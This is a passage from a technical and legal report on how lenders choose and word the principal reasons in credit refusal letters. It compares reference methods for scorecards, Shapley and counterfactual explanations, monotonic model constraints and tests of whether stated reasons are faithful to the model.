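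| US: FCRA key factors | People whose credit score a lender used in adverse action | The credit score | The score and up to four key factors, or five if enquiries are one | No fixed number of days; lenders can combine it with the ECOA notice | The scoring formula |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | People with an adverse outcome that an automated output materially influenced | The decision and the technology's role; the August draft adds principal reasons | Plain language; the August draft adds inferences, scores and the data behind them | Within 30 days of the decision, without a request; from 1 January 2027 | Trade secrets and legally protected information, if the deployer tells the consumer |
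| EU: GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | People subject to solely automated significant decisions, including scores on which others draw strongly | How the controller used the person's data to reach the result | The procedure and principles actually applied, in concise and intelligible form | Within one month of a request, with a possible two-month extension | Trade secrets, to the extent that an authority or court allows |
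| EU: Consumer Credit Directive Article 18 | Consumers whose credit assessment involves automated processing | The assessment and its effect on the decision | Clear and comprehensible, including logic and risks | On request; the lender must report a rejection without delay | No exception in Article 18 itself |
| EU: AI Act Article 86 | People whom a decision based on an Annex III high-risk system significantly affects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Clear and meaningful | On request, with no fixed deadline; in practice probably from 2 December 2027 | Whatever other EU or national law lawfully exempts |
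| UK: UK GDPR Articles 15 and 22C | People subject to significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | The decision and the logic involved | Information about the decision; meaningful information about the logic | Normally one month for an access request; no fixed deadline in Article 22C | Information that would harm others' rights, which can include trade secrets |

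## Selecting reasons from a simple scorecard

Choosing the principal reasons for a refusal is a problem even with the simplest model. The size of a reason depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with, and the model does not determine that comparison group.

### One refusal, three pairs of reasons

Suppose the car lender replaces its twenty-factor regression with a points scorecard of four factors: payment history, card utilisation (the share of the applicant's card limits in use), length of credit history, and recent applications for credit. The lender adds up the points and approves anyone with at least 235. The woman gets 80, 50, 30 and 20 points respectively, a total of 180, so the lender refuses her.

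*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes how such points are usually calculated. Analysts sort each factor into categories and give every category a "weight of evidence", the logarithm of the ratio of the share of defaulters in that category to the share of non-defaulters in it. If 30 per cent of defaulters but only 10 per cent of non-defaulters use more than 80 per cent of their card limits, that category's weight is log 3, or about 1.1. A logistic regression then multiplies the weights by its coefficients, and the analysts can rescale the results into points. Everyone in a category gets the same value for it, so someone using 85 per cent of her limits gets that value whether she has a spotless fifteen-year file or a two-year file with recent late payments.

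Because the points simply add up, dividing a shortfall among the factors takes one subtraction each. Write *a*ⱼ for the applicant's points on factor *j* and *r*ⱼ for the reference's points on it. The factor's contribution is

*c*ⱼ = *r*ⱼ − *a*ⱼ

and the contributions add up to the whole difference between the two totals. The same arithmetic works for the lender's old regression if the analysts use log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. The Wells Fargo procedure, set out in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), uses that scale too, though it also has to deal with factors that interact, which this card does not have.

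The lender still needs a reference to compare the applicant's points with. The table uses three: the maximum points on each factor, the average among all applicants, and the average among applicants who scored just above the pass mark. The two largest shortfalls against each reference are in bold.

| Factor | Applicant | Maximum | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, just above pass mark | Shortfall |
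|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 80 | 150 | 70 | 120 | **40** | 90 | 10 |
| Card utilisation | 50 | 125 | **75** | 75 | 25 | 72 | **22** |
| Length of history | 30 | 110 | **80** | 60 | **30** | 38 | 8 |
| Recent applications | 20 | 50 | 30 | 41 | 21 | 40 | **20** |
| Total | 180 | 435 | 255 | 296 | 116 | 240 | 60 |

If the letter had room for two reasons, the lender would cite length of history and utilisation in the first case, payment history and length of history in the second, and utilisation and recent applications in the third. Length of history is the largest shortfall against the maximum and the smallest against people who narrowly passed, even though the applicant's record and the scorecard are the same in all three cases.

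This example limits the reasons to two, although the CFPB's advice allows for four, because the card has only four factors and listing them all would not tell the applicant which ones mattered. Models with many more inputs have the same problem at a larger scale. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, 2021) describes two models at the credit bureau Equifax, one with 30 inputs and one with 56, and reports the top four or five inputs as reasons for the 30-input model.

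### What Regulation B allows

The CFPB's official commentary (comment 9(b)(2)-5) names both averages in the table as acceptable, the one for all applicants and the one for those at or slightly above the pass mark. With either average, the lender picks the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below it. The lender could therefore send this woman either of two letters with no reasons in common and still be following a method the CFPB names.

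This flexibility dates from the 1980s, when scorecards were spreading. Congress had left the details of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to the Federal Reserve Board, which wrote Regulation B and was responsible for it until the CFPB took over in 2011. The Board addressed the selection of reasons in interpretations and then in an official commentary, and it let lenders choose a method instead of prescribing a formula. It also published a checklist of sample reasons.

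The comment accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either named method. The CFPB does not define similarity. It might mean that the letters list the same factors, or list them in the same order. It might have to hold for every applicant, or only for most. A method could match one of the named methods for 95 per cent of refused applicants and still give this woman different reasons.

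The uncertainty matters for the first comparison in the table, which the comment does not mention. McBurnett and colleagues call this method "points below maximum" and describe it as an industry standard. For a logistic regression, the analyst subtracts the applicant's value on each input from the best possible value, multiplies the difference by the input's coefficient and ranks the results. In the example, the method shares one reason with each of the named methods but fully agrees with neither. A lender that wants to keep using it could apply both it and a named method to past refusals and count how often the reasons in the letters differ. That could provide evidence of similarity, but the lender would still have to decide how many differences are too many.

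The rule against leaving out a principal reason doesn't determine which reference to use, because payment history is the leading reason under one named method and a minor one under the other. Barocas and colleagues find a similar ambiguity in the law and conclude that a broad range of explanations that highlight particular factors could qualify as principal reasons. Once the lender has fixed its method, the rule is more useful because it stops the lender from dropping a factor that would be awkward to disclose. For the same reason, a lender should not choose the reference separately for each applicant.

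### What each reference is good for

Comparing each score with its maximum shows where the applicant lost the most points. The method is easy to compute and stays the same until somebody changes the card. It also needs no data about other people, which fits McBurnett and colleagues' argument that a lender must be able to explain a decision from the individual's own data alone.

The weakness of measuring each factor against its maximum score is that it favours factors with a wide range of points. An applicant can lose at most 50 points for recent applications on this card, so even someone who scored zero on that factor would often see other factors listed instead. The maximum is also far above what the lender requires. The woman is 80 points short of the maximum for length of history, but applicants who barely qualified for the loan averaged only 38 points on it, 8 more than she has. A letter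 that lists her short history first could lead her to see it as the main obstacle, though most of those applicants probably had short histories too.

Comparing her with the average of all applicants shows where she is weaker than the typical applicant. A lender can estimate this average from a large sample, so it should be fairly stable from month to month, but it depends on who applies. If an advertising campaign brought in younger people and the average for length of history fell from 60 to 50, with the other averages unchanged, utilisation would replace length of history in the woman's letter. The CFPB lets lenders calculate the averages either when they develop the system or while they use it, so two lenders with identical scorecards and applicants could still give different reasons.

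A more serious problem appears at a lender that refuses most people. The average applicant there may score well below the pass mark, so someone who narrowly fails could beat the average on every factor. The lender would then have no shortfall to report as a reason for refusing her. This can't happen if she is compared with the average of applicants at or above the pass mark, because their average total is always higher than hers and she must fall short on at least one factor.

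That is one argument for comparing her with people who just passed. The main argument, from Shanklin and colleagues, is that a reference near the approval line fits the question a refusal letter is meant to answer. They add that this comparison also serves the law's educational purpose, because it shows applicants where they fell short of qualifying. On this view, utilisation and recent applications are the right reasons, since they account for 42 of the 60 points between her score and the average for people who just passed.

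The case is good but incomplete, because "slightly above" has no fixed width and a narrow band may contain too few people for reliable averages. If the lender widened the band until its averages lay halfway between the last two references in the table, the leading reasons would be payment history, at 25 points, and utilisation, at 23.5, a fourth different pair. Sudjianto and Burakov show how much the choice of people can matter even among those who passed narrowly. In their simulation, which used a more complex model, an applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 per cent of her revolving credit. The delinquency contributed most to her shortfall when she was compared with a broad sample of near-passing applicants, but revolving credit contributed most when she was compared with those who had more similar delinquency histories and used 27 per cent of their credit on average.

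The notice is also meant to help people correct errors, and the near-pass reference can fail to do this. Suppose the woman's payment history score is low because the bureau put someone else's missed payments in her file. With the error fixed, she might get the full 150 points, for a total of 250 and an approval. But her payment history score is only 10 points below that of people who just passed, so the letter leaves it out and gives her no reason to check it. The letter does mention recent applications, but even a perfect score there would raise her total only to 210. The all-applicants comparison would have listed payment history first.

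A lender that has to pick one reference should probably still pick the near-pass average, because the letter explains why the applicant missed the pass mark. It could reduce the risk of hiding an error by adding a third reason when the applicant lost enough points on another factor to reverse the decision. For this woman, the third reason would be payment history or length of history, either of which could supply the missing 55 points by itself.

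### From factors to words

#### Grouping the inputs

The lender has to decide what counts as one factor before ranking them. In the example, payment history is a single factor with a shortfall of 40 points against all applicants. If the scorecard had split it into three inputs (the number of late payments, the time since the last one, and debts in collection), the shortfalls might have been 15, 14 and 11. None of them would have made the top two, so the letter would have cited length of history and utilisation and left out the woman's late payments, even though they lowered her score as much as before.

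Sudjianto and Burakov's rule for one common case is to treat card balance, credit limit and utilisation as one block, because utilisation is the balance divided by the limit. An analyst who replaced only one of the three would create a record that no applicant could have. Giving a separate reason for each could also use most of a letter to repeat one fact.

A group can also be too broad. If the lender merged utilisation and recent applications into "use of credit", the new factor would rank first in the comparison with all applicants, with 46 points, but the applicant would not know whether to pay down her cards or stop applying for new ones. The CFPB's accuracy requirement is a reason to use the narrowest group that still makes sense on its own. Analysts should set the groups before they see any rankings, because regrouping afterwards can move almost any factor into or out of the letter.

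#### Reason codes

Scoring companies provide much of the wording through reason codes. A reason code is a short label that a scoring system returns with a score, and a table links each code to a sentence for the letter. The US credit-scoring company FICO published a list that includes "Too many inquiries last 12 months" and "Length of time accounts have been established" (FICO, 2013). FICO says it considered federal regulators' concerns when writing the statements, and it recommends that lenders consult it and their own lawyers before changing them. The system is still in use, and FICO has since updated the list (FICO, 2025).

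One factor on a card may correspond to several codes. For payment history, FICO has separate statements for several problems, including a serious delinquency, a delinquency that is too recent and the number of accounts with a delinquency. If the lender knows only that the woman lost 70 points for payment history, it can't tell which statement applies to her. Someone has to check her record or design the card so that each category of points has its own code.

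Lenders can also misread the codes, because the same code can mean different things in different versions of the score. On the 2013 list, code 04 means too many bank revolving accounts in some versions and a lack of recent instalment loan information in others. A lender that buys scores from more than one bureau and uses the wrong table would send a false reason even if the model had no fault. Giving wrong reasons can cost a lender money. The FTC, a US consumer protection agency, alleged that the retailer J.C. Penney had refused credit applicants either without reasons or with the wrong ones. Under the proposed settlement, the company would pay a civil penalty and send a written statement of the correct reasons to people it had already refused.

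#### Vague reasons

An earlier dispute with the same retailer concerned reasons that were accurate but hard to use. Sara Higgins sued Penney after it refused her a store card in 1984. Penney had told her that her score was too low and that the factors with the most effect were "credit bureau/delinquent history", "type of bank accounts" and "type of credit references". The second reason meant she had a savings account but no checking account, and the third meant she had no major bank card or petrol card.

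In *Higgins v. JC Penney, Inc.* (1986), federal judge Limbaugh ruled for the company on what he called a close question. He found that the company's reasons were about as specific as those on the Federal Reserve Board's sample list, and that the Board had already told lenders they need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone. He wrote that without the Board's rules he would probably have found a violation. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had been stricter in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983), holding that a lender could not cite insufficient credit references without explaining how they were insufficient. Limbaugh declined to follow that decision because it contradicted the Board.

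His argument that Higgins could work out the rest is not very convincing. She knew she had only a savings account, but she had to guess that Penney preferred checking accounts, and a saver might well assume the opposite. Her letters are better evidence. After reading the reason about delinquency, she disputed having a history of late payments, so she had learned from it what to challenge. The Senate committee behind the 1976 law also seems to have expected more than the name of a factor. It wanted applicants to learn "where and how their credit status is deficient", and its examples included a short residence in the area and a recent change of job.

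Regulation B still allows a lender to give only a factor's name. A lender that wants the applicant to understand the reason should at least add the direction. FICO does this in many of its statements but not all; "Number of established accounts", for example, could mean too many or too few. VantageScore's *ReasonCode*, a lookup page from another scoring company, adds a longer explanation for each code. For the statement that the average time since accounts opened is too recent, it explains that new accounts have too little history to show responsible behaviour, and that someone with several may become overextended.

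#### Counter-intuitive reasons

Some factors lower people's scores in ways they would not expect. FICO's 2013 list has a statement for owing too much on revolving accounts and another that reads "No recent revolving balances". A person who stopped using her credit cards because she wanted to look more careful could lose points for it. If her letter said only "revolving balances", she would probably conclude that she owed too much and continue to avoid using her cards, which would keep her score down.

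The CFPB does not let a lender replace such a factor, such as "age of automobile", with one that sounds more sensible. The best the lender can do is state the factor and its direction plainly, and add a sentence on why it is in the scorecard if the lender knows. It may not know, because a scorecard's points reflect a pattern in past defaults, and nobody may have established what causes that pattern. In that case, "applicants with no recent card balance have repaid less often in our records" is more honest than an invented rationale.

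### The notices side by side

The lender needs a few facts from the woman's file to write her letter. Suppose she made one card payment 60 days late last year, is using 85 per cent of her card limits, opened her oldest account two years ago and applied for credit five times in the past six months. The table gives the reasons part of each notice, first with only the factor names and then with the direction and her own details.

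| | Compared with the maximum | Compared with all applicants | Compared with applicants just above the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare factor names | We refused your application because of: 1. Length of credit history. 2. Card utilisation. | We refused your application because of: 1. Payment history. 2. Length of credit history. | We refused your application because of: 1. Card utilisation. 2. Recent applications for credit. |
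| With direction and details | 1. Your credit history is too short: your oldest account is two years old. 2. You are using too much of your card limits: 85 per cent. | 1. You paid a card bill 60 days late last year. 2. Your credit history is too short: your oldest account is two years old. | 1. You are using too much of your card limits: 85 per cent. 2. You have applied for credit too often: five times in the past six months. |

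The woman would probably respond differently to each notice. The first might persuade her to pay down her cards and wait for her accounts to age. After the second, she might check whether the late payment was hers. The third lists two things she can change within months, but if she raised both only to the level of applicants who barely passed, she would have 222 points and the lender would refuse her again.

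Regulation B does not require the lender to name the comparison it used, but the lender may add a line such as "compared with applicants we narrowly approved". If the third notice included that line, the applicant would be less likely to take the omission of her payment history as a sign that it was good.

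## Selecting reasons from a complex model

The scorecard's arithmetic works because each factor takes the same number of points off the applicant's score whatever else is in her file. In neural networks and boosted trees (large sets of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones), one factor can change the effect of another. High card utilisation might barely matter for someone with a twenty-year credit history but count heavily against someone whose first card is a year old. Statisticians call this an interaction. Once a model contains one, subtraction no longer gives a single figure for each factor's contribution.

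### Two factors that interact

Suppose the car lender switches to a neural network that uses only length of history and utilisation. The table shows the network's predicted log-odds of default for the applicant, an approved reference and the two mixtures of them. Higher values mean more risk.

| | Reference's utilisation | Applicant's utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Reference's history | −3 | −2 |
| Applicant's history | −2.5 | 0 |

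The applicant's log-odds are 0 and the reference's are −3, so the lender has a gap of 3 to explain. If an analyst first gives the applicant the reference's longer history, the log-odds fall to −2, which attributes 2 to history and leaves 1 for utilisation. If the analyst changes utilisation first, the log-odds fall to −2.5, which attributes 2.5 to utilisation and leaves 0.5 for history. Both calculations account for the whole gap, but they rank the two factors in opposite orders.

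In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo average the two answers. Write *f* for the log-odds, *a*₁ and *a*₂ for the applicant's values and *r*₁ and *r*₂ for the reference's. The contributions are

*E*₁ = ½{[*f*(*a*₁, *a*₂) − *f*(*r*₁, *a*₂)] + [*f*(*a*₁, *r*₂) − *f*(*r*₁, *r*₂)]}

*E*₂ = ½{[*f*(*a*₁, *a*₂) − *f*(*a*₁, *r*₂)] + [*f*(*r*₁, *a*₂) − *f*(*r*₁, *r*₂)]}

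Each bracket measures the effect of changing one factor while the other stays fixed, at the applicant's value in one bracket and at the reference's in the other. In the example, history gets ½(2 + 0.5) = 1.25 and utilisation gets ½(1 + 2.5) = 1.75. These add up to 3 because the steps in each order add up to 3. Without an interaction, the two brackets in each formula would be equal and the method would reduce to subtraction.

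If a regression contains a product term *b*₁₂*x*₁*x*₂, the first factor's share of it under these formulas is *b*₁₂(*a*₁ − *r*₁)(*a*₂ + *r*₂)/2. This is the coefficient times the change in the first factor times the midpoint between the second factor's two values.

### Baseline Shapley

With more factors, there are more orders to average over. Let *v*(*S*) be the log-odds when the factors in a set *S* take the applicant's values and all the others take the reference's. For a model with *K* factors, the contribution of factor *k* is

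*E*ₖ = Σ [|*S*|! (*K* − |*S*| − 1)! / *K*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*k*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *k*, and |*S*| is the number of factors in the set. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the factors in *S* change before *k* does. (The general formula in the paper omits the "− 1", apparently a misprint, since its weights would not add up to 1.)

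The weights come from Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Sundararajan and Najmi adapted them in 2020 to compare a case with a fixed reference and called the result Baseline Shapley. An analyst only has to run the model on every combination of values from the case and the reference. That takes 8 runs for three factors and 1,024 for ten, and Nair and colleagues consider the method practical for up to about 20 factors.

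They work in log-odds because lenders usually fit their models on that scale, though the same arithmetic would also divide a difference in probabilities. They accept any approved reference, so choosing one raises the same difficulties as it does for a scorecard. They merge strongly correlated inputs before ranking because the model's output is unreliable for combinations of values unlike those of anyone in the data.

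The paper's worked example uses simulated data on 50,000 card customers, a neural network with ten inputs and a cut-off at a 25 per cent probability of default. The table shows the contributions for two refused applicants, with the inputs merged into five groups. The reference has a default probability of 1.6 per cent.

| Group | Applicant with 29.4% risk | Share of gap | Applicant with 85.8% risk | Share of gap |
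|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of credit history | 1.925 | 59.4% | 1.785 | 30.2% |
| Credit inquiries | 1.173 | 36.2% | 0 | 0% |
| Past-due accounts and amounts | 0 | 0% | 4.476 | 75.7% |
| Balances | 0.126 | 3.9% | −0.328 | −5.5% |
| Utilisation | 0.018 | 0.5% | −0.018 | −0.3% |

The first applicant's reasons are a short credit history and too many inquiries. The second applicant's reasons are past-due accounts and a short credit history. Balances slightly lowered the second applicant's risk relative to the reference, so they cannot be a reason for refusing the application.

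Grouping changed the second applicant's results. When the researchers treated all ten inputs separately, three of the four largest contributions were measures of past-due debt. The group's value, 4.476, also differed slightly from the sum of its three parts, 4.546. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore warn that analysts cannot generally calculate a value for each input and add them up. They have to switch each group as a whole.

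Sudjianto and Burakov also note two limits of grouping. Nobody checks whether the combination of groups is plausible. A large contribution from a group for revolving credit also does not show which problem the letter should mention, just as lost points for payment history on the scorecard do not.

### SHAP and LIME

SHAP, a widely used method that Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, averages over orders in the same way but does not use a single reference profile. At each step, it averages the model's output over the population's values for the factors not yet included, given the applicant's values for those already included. The contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output.

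That average may be a poor benchmark for a refusal. McBurnett and colleagues give the example of a consumer who scores 600 when the average is 675. Her contributions, some positive and some negative, add up to −75. They explain why her score differs from the average, but she was refused for missing a pass mark, which might be far from 675. An analyst can fix this by comparing her with a chosen profile instead of the population, which makes SHAP much the same as Baseline Shapley.

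Averaging over similar people can also attribute part of a score to a factor that the model ignores. Suppose the network gives no weight to recent applications for credit, but people who make many applications also tend to miss payments. Learning that someone has made five applications raises her expected risk, so SHAP in its original form can attribute some of her score to them. A US lender that gave this as a reason would be citing a factor it had not scored, which the official commentary on Regulation B does not allow. Baseline Shapley gives the factor exactly zero, because switching its value never changes the output. Versions of SHAP that draw the missing values independently of the known ones also give it zero.

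Analysts who use population averages must also choose the scale on which to average. Sudjianto and Burakov take a case in which the log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4. Averaging the log-odds gives 2, but averaging the corresponding probabilities and converting the result to log-odds gives 1.05. Two analysts using the same model and population could therefore get different contributions.

LIME's straight line is reliable only near the applicant, as the law-school example showed. Nair and colleagues therefore argue that LIME won't work when the refused applicant and the approved reference are far apart. Suppose history and utilisation are both 0 for the reference and 1 for the applicant, and the log-odds rise by 4 times their product. Near the applicant, the slope for each factor is 4. A line with those slopes predicts that moving both factors to their reference values would lower the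 log-odds by 8, but they actually fall by 4.

For a refusal letter, Baseline Shapley is the best of the three methods. It uses the actual model, and the lender can choose a reference that fits the question the letter has to answer. But the way it divides an interaction's effect among factors can still leave out the one the applicant most needs to know about.

### What dividing an interaction can hide

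Shanklin and colleagues show this with an example of four factors. A short history and high utilisation add 4 to an applicant's log-odds, but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. Baseline Shapley splits the 4 equally, so history and utilisation get 2 each. A letter with two reasons would therefore list delinquency and inquiries.

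Correcting either history or utilisation alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. Suppose the reference has log-odds of −7 and the lender refuses anyone above −1, a default probability of about 27 per cent. The applicant's log-odds are then 2.5. If the credit bureau has misreported her utilisation, correcting the mistake would bring her to −1.5 and get her approved, but the letter gives her no reason to check it. Correcting delinquency alone would leave her at −0.5 and correcting inquiries alone at 0, so she would still be refused in either case.

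Shanklin and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which a penalty applies if either of two factors is adverse. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place because of the other, so neither factor would count if factors were ranked by the effect of correcting each alone. The table compares the two cases, using a penalty of 4 in both.

| Factor | Baseline Shapley, both cases | Fall if corrected alone, penalty needs both | Fall if corrected alone, penalty needs either |
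|---|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Baseline Shapley gives the same numbers in both cases, although the applicant can remove the penalty by fixing either factor in the first and must fix both in the second. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone works poorly even in the first case. It would put history and utilisation in the letter, but correcting both lowers the log-odds by only 4, because either correction removes the whole penalty. Correcting delinquency and inquiries lowers them by 5.5, and correcting utilisation and delinquency lowers them by 7.

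Shanklin and colleagues conclude that in such cases the purposes of the notice count against the Shapley ranking but do not provide a rule to replace it. That seems right, but a lender need not rely on one ranking alone. It could select its reasons with Baseline Shapley, then rerun the model with each factor corrected alone and each pair corrected together. With four factors, this takes only ten extra runs. As with the scorecard, the lender could then add any factor whose correction would reverse the decision. It could also treat a known interaction as one reason, such as "high card use on a short credit history", which would rank first in both cases.

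### Counterfactual explanations

Another option is to stop dividing the gap and look for changes that would have led to approval. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* describes the ideal counterfactual as the closest possible world in which the model gives a different result. To find one, an analyst solves an optimisation problem. In the notation of Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, a review of 39 papers on such methods, the search looks for an altered application *x*′ that minimises

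*d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) = *y*′

where *x* is the original application, *d* measures the distance between the two, *f* here is the model's decision and *y*′ is approval. Many methods turn the condition into a penalty for missing the desired result, which makes the problem easier for standard software to solve.

The numerically smallest change may not be useful, so later methods add requirements. They limit the search to features a person can change, which rules out suggestions such as a lower age. They penalise changes to many features at once, and combinations unlike any in the training data. Some also account for known causal links, such as that a person gets older while earning a degree.

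Counterfactuals handle interactions well and can distinguish two cases that the Shapley contributions cannot. If the penalty requires both factors, a search would quickly find that lowering utilisation alone is enough. If either factor triggers the penalty, the search would find that the applicant has to change both.

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) makes a related case against letters built from attributions. It uses "reasons without recourse" to describe explanations listing features that would not lead to approval even if the person changed them. The paper instead scores each feature by the chance that changing it would produce the desired outcome. This suits an applicant who wants to know what to do next, but a past bankruptcy could score zero even if it was the main reason for the refusal.

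#### Four assumptions

Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions behind explanations that highlight a few features, whether as counterfactuals or as principal reasons.

The first is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. They use a model with two features, income and time in the current job. Suppose a lender adds income in thousands of dollars to twice the number of years in the job and requires a total of 50. An applicant with $40,000 and three years has 46, so the counterfactual is an extra $4,000 of income. That is correct under the formula, but if he follows it in the obvious way, by taking a new job at $45,000, his years go back to zero and his total falls to 45. If he instead stays another year and gets a raise of only $2,000, he reaches 50.

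The second assumption is that training data can show how to compare different features. To find the smallest change, developers must decide how much income counts as much as a year in a job, and they usually base this on the spread of each feature in their data. A year in a job might equal $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's. Neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for a particular applicant, who may be able to get a raise next week or not for years.

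The third is that the features matter only for this decision. But a man who needs a new job for its health insurance should not stay in his old one to improve his credit application. A letter can also do harm by omission. If it tells him to earn more and owe less but doesn't mention that the lender considers how long he has held his job, he may change jobs to earn more and be denied again.

The fourth assumption is that the model is stable, that moving in the suggested direction always helps, and that the outcome is simply yes or no. Lenders retrain their models, so advice that takes a year to follow may be out of date by then. Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations, have argued that the law should make lenders honour them as promises. Someone who gets only halfway to the suggested value, or overshoots it, can also end up worse off if the model's output does not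 move steadily in one direction as that value changes. Loan decisions are also rarely just yes or no, because loans have different terms. The easiest route to approval might lead to a high-interest loan, and a lender free to choose which counterfactual to disclose could pick the one that earns it the most.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* recommends offering several counterfactuals in many situations. Applicants can then pick one that suits their lives, but disclosing more counterfactuals also reveals more of the lender's model.

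A US lender cannot use a counterfactual in place of the principal reasons, but it could add one as advice. The lender should then describe an action instead of a feature value, mention anything the applicant must keep unchanged, and say how long the advice will hold.

### Comparisons of the methods

McBurnett and colleagues compared methods on real credit data in 2021. All the researchers worked for Equifax, which sells NeuroDecision, the constrained neural network that performed best in their paper. Each input to NeuroDecision can move the score in only one direction, so a larger past-due amount, for example, can never raise the score.

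Their first test used a logistic regression to explain a NeuroDecision network. For consumers whom the network scored at 400, the regression's scores ranged from 348 to 563. The two models' reasons differed in content or order for 95 per cent of consumers. For one consumer, the regression's leading reason was bank card utilisation, which was not among the network's top four reasons, and the network's leading reason was the number of debts in collection. This is good evidence against explaining one model with another, although the 95 per cent includes cases where only the order differed.

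Their second test compared NeuroDecision with an unconstrained network. Both used the same 56 inputs to predict missed payments on subprime car loans. The reasons differed in content or order 99.79 per cent of the time. But the networks are different models that produce different scores, so their reasons should often differ, and a difference does not show that either explanation is false.

The individual examples are more worrying. The unconstrained network gave people higher scores when they had more debt past due. In a third test, on 45,000 customers of a European lender, an unconstrained boosted-tree model rewarded one consumer for taking on a larger repayment relative to income, according to SHAP. SHAP may have described both models correctly, but a correct reason taken from such a model could encourage an applicant to borrow more. A few chosen examples don't show how often this happens,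 but they support the researchers' view that how a lender builds its model matters more than how it explains it.

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) ranked ten methods against the Act. For the right to an explanation in Article 86, they looked for faithfulness, stability and brevity. SHAP came first with 0.80 out of 1. Anchors, which produces short if-then rules, scored 0.68, and RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to build sets of rules, scored 0.67. Their ratings and formula also give 0.67 to DiCE, which finds counterfactuals, and 0.40 to LIME.

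These scores are expert opinions, not results of tests on credit models. ChatGPT drafted the ratings from 1 to 5, and the researchers revised each one after reviewing the literature. Baseline Shapley was not among the ten methods. SHAP got full marks for naming only factors that matter, but whether it does so depends on which version an analyst uses. The ranking is a reasonable guide to which methods to try first, but Sovrano and colleagues say that a high score does not prove compliance.

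### Constraining the model

A lender can avoid some of these problems by restricting what the model may learn. The most common restriction is monotonicity, which means that raising a given input can only raise the predicted risk, or only lower it. Nair and colleagues argue that every credit model should have it wherever lenders know which direction makes sense. If the reference is at least as good as the applicant on every constrained factor, none of those factors can get a contribution with the wrong sign. Improving one of them can't lower the applicant's score, even if she falls short of the target or overshoots it.

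Monotonicity does not settle how to divide an interaction among its factors. Both cases from Shanklin and colleagues are monotone, since making a factor worse never lowers the risk. A lender can address this problem by limiting interactions, for example by allowing only the effects of single factors and pairs. Ten factors form at most 45 pairs, few enough for analysts to inspect each one and decide how a letter should describe it before they use the model.

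Requiring a model to be monotonic often reduces its accuracy only slightly. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, fitted boosted trees with and without the constraint to five public datasets, using three software packages. The table gives the average results. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

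| Dataset | Training records | Inputs constrained | Loss of AUC | Rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German consumer credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

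A loss of 1 per cent would reduce an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.79. Results for individual packages ranged from a loss of 2.9 per cent to a gain of 0.5 per cent. The gain was on the German data, whose test set of 300 people is too small to distinguish the gain from chance. The Polish result is a warning for lenders that set prices from predicted probabilities, because the constraint damaged those probabilities much more than the ranking of borrowers. But that result comes from data on companies and a model with 41 constrained inputs.

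Two other comparisons gave similar results. In the simulated data of Nair and colleagues, the constrained network had a slightly higher AUC on new cases than the unconstrained one, 0.797 against 0.787. On the European loans, McBurnett and colleagues report a Gini coefficient, another measure of ranking, of 0.421 for NeuroDecision with 30 inputs and 0.424 for unconstrained boosted trees with 80. None of these studies separately measured how much limiting interactions reduces predictive performance.

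The constraint does the most harm where the true relationship changes direction. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, higher card utilisation lowers the risk of default for some people with a young credit file, little card use and no serious delinquency, but always raises it for people with long histories. A model that must treat higher utilisation as worse for everyone would get the first group wrong. Koklev left inputs unconstrained when the evidence on direction was mixed, and Nair and colleagues constrained only six of their ten inputs and left utilisation unconstrained.

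A car lender with a hundred thousand past loans would therefore probably lose little by constraining the factors whose direction it is sure of. If it has only a few thousand, it should fit the model with and without the constraints and measure the difference before deciding.

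## Checking that the stated reasons are true of the model

A lender can give a false reason for a decision even when its model is well constrained. Its analysts might rank the features' contributions by size and ignore their signs, or take the wording from an out-of-date table of reason codes. The lender therefore has to test whether its stated reasons are faithful to the model. Researchers have published many tests of faithfulness, but an explanation can pass one and fail another.

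### Three tests and how they conflict

Let *s*(*x*) be the model's score for application *x*, with higher scores counting towards refusal, and let *R* be the set of factors a letter names. Let *x*[*R*] be the application with the factors in *R* unchanged and all others set to neutral values. Let *x*[−*R*] be the application with the factors in *R* set to neutral values and all others unchanged.

Sufficiency measures how much of the score disappears when only the named factors remain:

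SUFF = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*[*R*])

A low figure is good, because it means the named factors were enough to produce the score. Comprehensiveness measures how much of the score disappears without the named factors:

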